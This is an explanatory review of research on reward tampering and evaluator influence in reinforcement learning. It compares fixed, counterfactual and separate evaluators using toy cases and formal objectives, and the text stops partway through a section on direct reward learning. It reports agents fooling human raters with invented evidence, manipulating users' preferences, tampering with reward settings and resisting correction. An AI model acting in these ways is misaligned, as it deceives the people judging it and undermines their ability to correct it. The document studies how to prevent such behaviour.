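# Evaluating AI agents with fixed, counterfactual or separate evaluators

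## How an agent can change the judgment that rewards it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses actions, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent did or brought about. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to make the total reward as large as possible. In a board game, the reward can be the final score. Nobody knows how to write such a function for a chatbot or a news feed, so developers get the numbers from people, by asking for ratings or counting clicks. An agent rewarded this way can increase its reward by doing the task better, as in the board game, but also by changing the people whose judgment produces the numbers.

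Researchers have proposed three kinds of evaluator that might prevent an agent from changing the judgment that rewards it. A fixed evaluator is a record of the user's preferences from before they interacted with the agent. A counterfactual evaluator is the judgment the user would have given if the agent had not influenced them. A separate evaluator is someone other than that user.

### Training from human judgment

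Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. Developers collect human evaluations of sample outputs, train a reward model (a network that predicts those evaluations) and then optimise the policy against the reward model, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. The developers may want correct answers, but the policy is trained on a network's prediction of a hurried person's opinion of each answer. The opinions may come from paid annotators or from users. OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users.

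An agent needs no ill will to change the judgment that rewards it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, from the agent's decision through to its reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. Its example is a recommender system rewarded for clicks. The posts it picks affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, posts that stir up strong emotions can raise the click rate. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the incentive exists only if the content influences the user's opinion and the new opinion influences the reward. A missing path in the diagram rules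 the incentive out, but a path can exist without carrying an effect worth exploiting.

There is decent evidence that what a chatbot says can change a person's judgment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment and four with a control chatbot. The instructed chatbot moved ratings by roughly 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, towards strictness or leniency as directed, and the effect had grown two weeks later. The control chatbot did not change ratings. Participants did not notice the persuasive intent and found both chatbots equally likable. The sample is small, and because the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the experiment shows that a chatbot can change a judge's opinion but not whether training for reward would lead an agent to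 do so. Chatbots may also shift people's views without being instructed to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, reports that AI emotional support shifts preferences even when people have not chosen it.

### Changing a judge and fooling a judge

An agent can change its judge's preferences or moods, or it can leave them unchanged and give the judge false beliefs about what the agent did. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two using a grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, some tiles hold the settings of the reward function, and an agent that steps on them can change the value of a rock from minus one to plus one. The policy that earns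 the most reward is then to make both objects count and collect them all. In another version, the agent can't reach the settings, but it can stick fake diamonds onto the camera view that the reward function reads. The policy that earns the most reward is then to cover the view in fakes and walk to the goal area, and the agent is rewarded even though the reward function still assigns diamonds the value its designers intended.

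Wen and colleagues show that a model can learn to fool human judges. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and hired people to check the results: 35 evaluators with three minutes per answer, and ten students with ten minutes per program. After training, evaluators approved the answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and the programs 14.3 points more often, although correctness barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task. The model had learned to do things like select or invent evidence, and the programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write while failing harder ones. The evaluators' preferences had not changed,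 since they earned more for correct verdicts and presumably still wanted to give them. With unlimited time they might well have caught more errors, so the exact rates apply to hurried checking of this kind.

With real people, it can be hard to tell whether an agent has deceived its judge or changed the judge's preferences, because a judgment depends on both beliefs and preferences, and a rating doesn't show which of them changed. The useful test is whether the judge knows what the agent did. Suppose a system shows someone videos that lead them to believe a conspiracy theory. They now have a false belief about the world, but if they know which videos the system showed them and now like those videos, the system has changed its judge without deceiving them about what it did.

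### Bob and the conspiracy content

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces notation for evaluators who change. A person's cognitive state, $\theta$, is everything internal that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score a person in state $\theta$ would give to action $a$ when it takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. The Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, has a single reward function $R$, whereas this model has one for every $\theta$. It also has a transition rule, $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, under which each action can change the person as well as the world. The same action may therefore have several scores, and the model does not specify which one counts.

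Their simplest case is Bob, who starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in the state $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$, or does nothing, which returns him to $\theta_{\text{natural}}$ or leaves him there. The paper's appendix gives these rewards, for a case with the same mathematical structure:

| Bob's state when he judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
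|---|---|---|
| $\theta_{\text{natural}}$ | 10 | −100 |
| $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$ | −100 | 100 |

Suppose now that Bob's state at each step supplies the score for that step. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. Doing nothing throughout earns $10H$. Showing conspiracy content throughout costs 100 at the first step, while Bob still judges as his old self, and earns 100 at each of the remaining $H-1$ steps, which makes $100H-200$ in total. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three steps influence wins by 100 to 30, and over ten by 800 to 100. Mixed policies do no better at these longer horizons, since a pause after the conversion costs 100 and a delay before it swaps a step worth 100 for one worth 10. So once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a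 conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. (A table elsewhere in the appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the sums bear out the main text.)

Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy makes the change, given a long enough horizon. They also argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already maximise something close to this sum, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it would not protect a reader from clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and damages trust later.

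Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers show Bob is better off converted only if we can add up well-being over time and put the scores of his two selves on one scale, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. They also point out that good and bad influence cannot be distinguished by reward structure alone. The numbers come from an appendix case about Diana, who is tired on her couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but is glad of the nudging once she is energised. Her rewards match Bob's exactly, yet plenty of people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. The judgment that converting Bob wrongs him therefore needs more than the rewards, which show only that converting him scores higher. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues similarly that what an aligned system should do is underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's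 changing preferences count.

### Three ways to cut the link

Ordinarily, the agent's action affects the user's state, which affects the judgment that becomes the reward. Fixed, counterfactual and separate evaluators each remove a different part of this causal chain.

A fixed evaluator scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$, or by a reward model that developers stop updating before the interaction begins. This removes the arrow from the person's later state to the reward. However much Bob changes, each piece of conspiracy content still reduces the reward by 100. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose this for their recommender, rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions instead of for actual clicks. The model must then predict the original user's clicks. If its training data came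 from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions will reflect that influence, so they suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that, on one plausible reading of where the user model comes from, such a recommender still adapts to the way its content sways people, and so still influences them in a goal-directed way.

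A counterfactual evaluator lets the person's preferences move, but only as they would have moved without the agent's influence. It takes what actually happened and scores it by the states the person would have passed through under a harmless baseline policy, often one that does nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the do-nothing policy and $P$ is the probability of each state under it. This design removes the arrow from the agent's action to the state used for judging, though the reward still depends on a later state of the person. Bob would stay as he was if left alone, so the counterfactual and fixed evaluators give identical scores for him. Their scores differ for somebody who would have changed anyway. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt,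 2022) treats both designs as one operation. During training, the developers overwrite the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means, either with its value at the start or with a forecast of its value under the baseline.

A separate evaluator is a judge other than the user, such as a paid rater who reads transcripts under written guidelines. The reward then no longer depends directly on the user's state, but on the judgment of someone whose state the agent should have no way to change. This isolation is incomplete if the rater reads transcripts, because a persuasive transcript can influence the rater. The rater must also see some of the agent's work, and whatever the rater sees can mislead. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues hired accepted wrong answers even though they had no stake in them. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related scheme by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike,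 who moved recommenders to a different population of simulated users at every step so that a recommender would not benefit from users it had just changed. Because each recommender returned to the same users at regular intervals, the scheme weakened the incentive to change users but did not remove it.

These designs usually prevent an agent from changing its judge, but much less often from fooling it. A frozen reward function, for example, still gives reward when its input is a doctored camera view. The designs can also permit influence as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it changes how the person's reward function develops, compared with doing nothing. This definition covers side effects, which the analysis based on missing arrows in a causal diagram leaves out. An agent can shift a person's opinions while pursuing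 something else, even if it has no use for those opinions. In the simulated recommender of Farquhar and colleagues, even random recommendations caused some drift in preferences.

Each design can fail in a new way. A fixed evaluator can keep applying old preferences after the person has good reasons to drop them (lock-in). A counterfactual evaluator relies on a forecast of what the person would want without the agent's influence, and that forecast can be wrong. A separate evaluator may not know what the user needed. A comparison of the designs also has to consider how much data and computing each one needs and how much less useful it makes the agent. Changing the user may be most of the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, so a design that removes every reason to change people could also remove much of the help.

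## Formal analysis of scoring by preferences fixed in advance

### The initial-reward objective and lock-in

The sum that a fixed evaluator gives the agent to maximise is what Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective:

$$U_{\text{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

This sum differs from the one that led the agent to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist only in using $\theta_0$ at every step instead of $\theta_t$. The agent can't alter $\theta_0$, which is in the past, so the agent seems to have no reason to change Bob.

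If Bob has no taste for conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences, the objective works, and doing nothing is best at every horizon. If they record his preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy content earns 100 per step and doing nothing loses 100, for totals of 1,000 and −1,000 over ten steps. The best policy under this objective is then to keep showing him the content, although he would lose his taste for it after one step if the system left him alone. If he drops the theories by himself, the best policy is to convert him back, against his current wishes.

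Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which usually refers to advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society, and used it for a system that keeps one person unnaturally in one state. The objective preserves whatever preferences Bob had on the day of the recording, good or bad.

Some training methods come close to this objective. Developers could ask a user what he wants, build a reward model from his answers, and train a chatbot against that model in long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for a user called Charlie, who initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. They expect the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later.

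Lock-in can also stop people from discovering new tastes. In another of their imagined cases, a person and a robot play a cooking game in which each can carry onions to a pot or deliver finished soup. The person at first enjoys only deliveries, but comes to like whichever task she does. A robot scored by her initial taste has a reason to block her way to the pot, so that she never learns to like carrying onions. The incentive is weak in this game because a finished dish is worth 25 points and a delivery she enjoys adds at most one, so blocking her raises the robot's score only if the pair loses few dishes as a result. The incentive would be stronger if the two values were closer.

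### Derek the poet

Lock-in at least leaves the person unchanged, but an agent that serves someone's initial preferences can also have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he does become a poet, he will dislike it.

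The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to stay there. By his new preferences, this life scores −10 at every step. Those later scores aren't included in the sum, so the best policy would be the same if they were −10,000. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that serving a person's initial preferences may be arbitrarily bad by the person's later ones. Under the objective that scores each step by Derek's preferences at that step, which did so badly with Bob, the best policy is to leave Derek alone.

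In Derek's case the change of preferences comes with the new life. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues concede is rather implausible, the agent needs the change to succeed. A man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The agent can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three units, and he then drinks two. This result scores a perfect 0 by his initial preferences but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still short of his target.

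The example shows that an agent can gain by changing the man's preferences even when it is scored by his old ones. Preferences determine what people do as well as how they judge, so if the man's behaviour affects the score, changing what he wants can raise it.

### Agents that plan by their current reward function

Researchers first encountered the problem in machines that can rewrite their own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one called the Gödel machine, which searches for proofs about itself while it works on its task. It rewrites its code only after proving that doing so has higher expected utility than continuing to search. According to *Goedel Machines*, it might change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. For example, a machine that values diamonds would have to judge a switch to valuing rocks by its effect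 on diamonds, not by how many rocks it would gain.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result for agents that do not search for proofs. If an agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value by its current standards, it will not choose to modify its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives a formal model in which the agent's utility function can change from one step to the next.

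Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-reward-function optimisation. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function installed at step $t$. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step, so each future state $S_t$ gets its score from whatever function is installed when it arrives. An agent that follows the principle maximises

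$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

instead. It scores the whole simulated future by the function it has now. At the next step it plans again, using whatever function it has then. This makes the design more flexible than a record frozen for good, because a correction takes effect as soon as someone installs it. But the agent's plans may contradict each other. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

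Everitt and colleagues analyze the idea formally in their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. In the full version, the installed function initially rewards rocks, although the designers want diamonds. If the agent steps onto the user's square, the user corrects the settings. The tiles that change the settings are still there, and an ordinary agent still uses them so that both objects earn reward. A wall next to the starting square makes the direct route to the diamond lead past the user.

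An agent with the new objective behaves differently depending on whether it takes later changes in its own preferences into account. If it does, it can predict that it will stop collecting rocks once corrected, which would be a loss by its current standards. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. Because it judges outcomes by its current standards, it has no incentive to tamper with its reward function, but it also resists correction. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals in this way.

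Everitt and colleagues take the alternative from earlier work on agents that people can safely interrupt. This agent chooses each action as if it would keep pursuing its current goal forever, whatever happens to its settings. It therefore has no incentive to avoid the user or touch the tiles. It takes the direct route, the user corrects it on the way, and it gathers diamonds as intended. It has no incentive to seek correction either, so this outcome depends partly on where the wall is.

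Which agent is preferable depends on whether the developers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it. Their choice of learning algorithm may also produce one kind of agent or the other unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a learning method that estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, tend to produce agents that take changes to the reward function into account. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from each point on, tends to produce agents that ignore them.

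Their guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if other parties can read it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. This fails if users react to tampering in a way that tells the agent something useful, since it may then tamper in order to see the reaction.
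- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed at the time. This fails for a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes, because his present preferences are partly about his future ones.

An agent that accounts for the change in its own objective needs all three conditions, and its only remaining reason to influence the reward function is then to preserve it. An agent that ignores the change needs only privacy and rewards that depend on the state, and then has no reason to influence the function.

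These assumptions are reasonable for a file of settings on a computer but much less so for a person. Human preferences are almost never private in this sense, because people act on them. For example, the man who aims for three units of water drinks two. So the proof for the settings doesn't apply to the user when the agent's reward depends partly on the user's behaviour. It applies best when the user only judges the work and does nothing else that affects the score.

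### Recording preferences again

The obvious remedy for an outdated record is to make a new one periodically. Whether this helps depends, as before, on whether the agent plans beyond the next recording.

Carroll and colleagues analyse an extreme version, in which the agent replans at every step from the person's current preferences and ignores that they may change. This is essentially the agent that gathers diamonds in the gridworld. It does better with Derek than an agent following the frozen record. It still pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious, but it stops once he dislikes the life, whereas the other agent would have kept him at it. If Derek then drifts back to his old life and ambition, it will presumably start again. Bob gains nothing from the change. The agent won't convert him, but if he is a conspiracy theorist for any other reason when his preferences are recorded, it will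 keep him one, and at the next recording he will say that he wants more. If Bob started out without a taste for conspiracy content, the original record would have been better for him, because an agent still following it would have stopped showing him the content and let him recover.

So new recordings help people like Derek, who come to dislike what the system is doing to them, but not people whom the system or anything else has taught to like it.

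Now suppose that the agent does plan beyond the next recording, and that the developers record Bob's preferences at the start and again after ten steps, using each recording to score the following ten. Doing nothing for all twenty steps earns 200. The agent can earn more by behaving well for nine steps, which earns 90, and showing Bob conspiracy content at the tenth, which loses 100. The second recording then captures the preferences of a conspiracy theorist, so ten more steps of conspiracy content earn 1,000, for a total of 990. The second recording gives the agent a reason to convert Bob, which it did not have with a single recording, and makes the tenth step the best time to do it.

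Developers could try to train only agents that ignore future recordings, but the cycle of deployment and retraining can undo this. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result about recommender systems that choose each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching. The system plans only one step ahead, but each round of deploying it, collecting data and updating the predictions improves its policy for the long-term measure. In the ideal case, the process reaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. The proof assumes accurate predictions and an unchanging environment, and real recommenders have neither. Still, a system's planning horizon may differ from the one its designers specified.

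The developers could fix both failures in Bob's case simply by giving him a short break from the system before each recording, since he recovers after one step without conspiracy content. A break wouldn't work for someone whose change is permanent. It also departs from a fixed evaluator, because the developers would be trying to find out what Bob would want without the system's influence.

### Eight objectives compared

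Carroll and colleagues compare the initial-reward objective with seven others. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who initially has no taste for conspiracy theories, and for Derek, who is initially ambitious. The table assumes a horizon long enough to make converting Bob worthwhile.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
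| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
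| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

ParetoUD chooses among policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (UD), meaning that every self the person could become likes them at least as well as having the system do nothing. It picks one that can't be made better for any self without making it worse for another. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. An assistant following ParetoUD may therefore encourage either career.

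Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives in the table that leave Bob and Derek alone without relying on the designers' choice, and in these two cases they do it by never acting. They also don't get Diana to exercise, though she would have been glad of it. Privileged reward gives a good answer in both men's cases if the designers choose Bob's earlier self and Derek's later one, but they have no formula for making that choice. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they tried either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

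These toy problems prove only that each objective fails in at least one case, not how often it fails. A coding assistant that works from a fixed record of its user's preferences may never meet anyone like Derek. On the other hand, the objectives fail even though the analysis assumes that the designers know exactly what every possible self would want and how each action changes the person. Nobody has that information about a real user, but even perfect measurement would not remove the difficulty of choosing an objective.

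### Do earlier preferences deserve authority?

One could defend an assistant that keeps Derek writing poems by pointing out that he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. The strength of this defence depends on how much a person's past preferences count once he has lost them, which philosophers disagree about.

Luper reports in *Past Desires and the Dead* that Parfit held we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. On this view, once Derek hates writing poetry, nobody has his old ambition any more, and the assistant is making an existing person miserable for the sake of one who no longer exists. Luper has doubts about Parfit's argument. Parfit gave the view a deeper basis in an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), which argues that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees.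 If the psychological connection between a man and his younger self is weak enough, we may regard them almost as two people, and the younger one's promises bind the older one less.

Parfit also discussed a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to act on the aims one has now, without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues consider this broadly equivalent to the initial-reward objective, but add that the two may match only if the agent keeps replanning from current preferences. I think this qualification matters a great deal, because a person who follows the present-aim theory acts on new aims as soon as he has them. The theory therefore supports serving Derek's ambition today, but not scoring by a record of it after he has changed his mind.

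Another, more practical argument for using later preferences is that people learn. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI system should do when people's moral judgments shift over time. If the shift comes from thinking the cases through, the later judgments reflect better-formed preferences and the system should follow them. Recording preferences too early can also be misleading, since *Constructive Alignment* warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

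The best argument for using earlier preferences is that people sometimes ask for protection against their later selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If her latest preference always wins, she can never make such an arrangement, although people often make them with friends and doctors. The problem is worse if the assistant can influence her. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat vegetables. She would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, and her original request would be the only evidence that anything had gone wrong.

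The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have without deciding to, like the fox in the fable. Their later contentment is then poor evidence that they are better off, and an agent rewarded for contentment could earn its reward by lowering people's expectations. But adaptation can also be sensible. Someone who loses their hearing and comes to care less about concerts hasn't made a mistake, and it would be cruel for an assistant to keep booking them concert tickets based on their old preferences.

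Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise in which we decide by a weighted average of what our different selves value. A Cardiff University post on the same idea, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to a collective whose current self decides for all the others. The current self may favour its own values somewhat, but it owes consideration to future selves, and perhaps also to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. On this view, the old Derek would keep a limited claim if he had given up a good deal for poetry. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal an advance, but object that somebody still has to set the weights, and that a person who resets them at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

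Weighting a person's selves at different times raises a further problem when an agent causes the person to change. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves whose outlook is close to the current one, and Parfit allows old commitments to lose force as the psychological connection weakens. Both ideas are plausible for someone who has changed slowly with age. But if they were applied to Bob, the more a system changed him, the less his earlier objections would count against it.

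The cases seem to differ in how the change came about. We side with the earlier Bob because a system changed his tastes for its own reward, and with the later Charlie if he came to question his unhealthy thoughts by himself. *Moral Change or Noise?* likewise makes the choice between earlier and later judgments depend on why they differ. A record of initial preferences doesn't show why they later changed, so a fixed evaluator has to treat Bob's conversion and Charlie's recovery the same way.

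## Formal analysis of scoring by the preferences a person would have had

Under a counterfactual evaluator, Bob's conversion and Charlie's recovery differ in what would have happened without the agent. Charlie's new preferences count because he would have come to question his unhealthy thoughts anyway, while Bob's don't because he would not have taken up conspiracy theories. This evaluator is difficult to apply because nobody observes what would have happened, and somebody has to decide what "without the agent" means.

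### The counterfactual reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe this design for an agent whose reward function the user can update while the agent works. The developers choose a baseline policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that should have very little influence on the user's updates. The agent predicts how the user would have updated the reward function if it had followed that policy, and scores what really happens by the result:

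$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the real state of the world at step $t$, and $\tilde\Theta_t$ denotes the settings the reward function would have had at that step under the baseline. An ordinary agent maximises the same sum with the real settings, $\Theta_t$. The agent that uses $\tilde\Theta_t$ only has to predict what the user would have done if it had followed the baseline, without ever having to follow it.

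In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the settings reward rocks by mistake until the agent steps onto the user's square and the user corrects them. Suppose the baseline is to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent has already learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the settings would reward diamonds under the baseline, so it gathers diamonds. The actual settings don't affect its score, so it gains nothing by stepping on the tiles that change them or by avoiding the user.

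The agent that ignored future changes to its settings also gathered diamonds, but only because a wall forced it to pass the user. The counterfactual agent can plan for a correction before receiving it. Everitt and colleagues think this foresight may also make an agent more careful about side effects, since it has to allow for several reward functions the user might want.

### How an agent can steer what it learns

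Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a learning process needs so that the agent can't steer it. They study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. A learning process $\rho$ takes the complete history $h_n$ of the agent's $n$ actions and observations, and gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability, $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$. The agent's actions can affect what it learns because they are part of the history.

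A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. Let $\mu$ be an environment, meaning a full account of how the world responds to the agent, and let $\xi$ be the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, giving probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that

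$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

for every reward function and every history. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but not which reward function belongs to which environment.

Being unriggable is a weaker property. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is after the history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if

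$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, whatever the history $h_m$ so far. The agent may learn something surprising, but it can't expect any policy to move the average in a direction it prefers. A fair medical test has a similar property, since a patient can't make good news more likely by deciding to take it.

Their running example is a child who is choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say:

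| What the child believes about the parents' answers | Average reward function after asking | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Half banker, half doctor, whoever is asked | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor, whoever is asked | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker from the mother, doctor from the father | Riggable |

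If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If all four combinations of their answers are possible, the child can't expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, but whenever they disagree, the career depends on whom the child asked. In the riggable case, the child learns nothing by asking, and choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing the career.

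Suppose that asking the mother carries a one-point penalty, whichever career is right. Asking her still earns $10-1=9$, and asking the father earns 1, so the child asks the mother. But under the banker's reward function, asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9, and under the doctor's, 1 instead of 0. The child is certain to lose a point under both reward functions, and accepts this to be scored by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes such a trade if the process is unriggable, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the best policy to make one.

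An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white, with a reward if white wins, or as black, with a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

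Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same best policies as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. This applies to the chess player, so losing on purpose can be a best policy even under an uninfluenceable process. It matters which facts about the world determine the reward function, as well as whether the agent can change them.

### Making a learning process uninfluenceable

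Armstrong and colleagues show how to repair any learning process with a counterfactual, and explain the idea with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence the contents. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put that inside. If they tell it to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour had they never switched the agent on, it can still write its own, but doing so doesn't change what the envelope would have contained.

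The general construction takes a baseline policy $\pi$ and works out what the original learning process would have concluded under it in each environment:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The right-hand side contains the baseline, the environment and the original learning process, but not the agent's actual behaviour, so the result is uninfluenceable by definition.

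They tested the construction on a version of the career example in a small gridworld. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and every turn costs 0.1. It can visit either parent first. If it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely. The baseline is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct career is whatever she would say. They trained an ordinary agent and a counterfactual one by Q-learning, 1,000 times in each setting:

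| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the correct career | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walks over to hear it, because its reward function changes only when she answers. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids them and so keeps assigning banking a probability of one half. It takes the money and calculates its reward as 4.9, although its reward is negative when judged by the career that either parent would have named. When all four combinations of answers are possible, the ordinary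 agent asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

These results follow from the payoffs, so they provide little evidence about how often larger systems would behave this way. But they show that a standard learning algorithm finds such policies without help, including one that avoids a question whose answer would be unwelcome.

### Learning the intended reward directly

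An agent can also have an uninfluenceable learning process without a baseline. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The agent assumes that the user has an intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, that nothing it does can change. It tries to maximise that function and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. After receiving data $D_{t+1}$ from the user, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

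$$P(\Theta_*\mid D_{t+1},S_t,A_t)\;\propto\;P(D_{t+1}\mid\Theta_*,S_t,A_t)\,P(\Theta_*)$$

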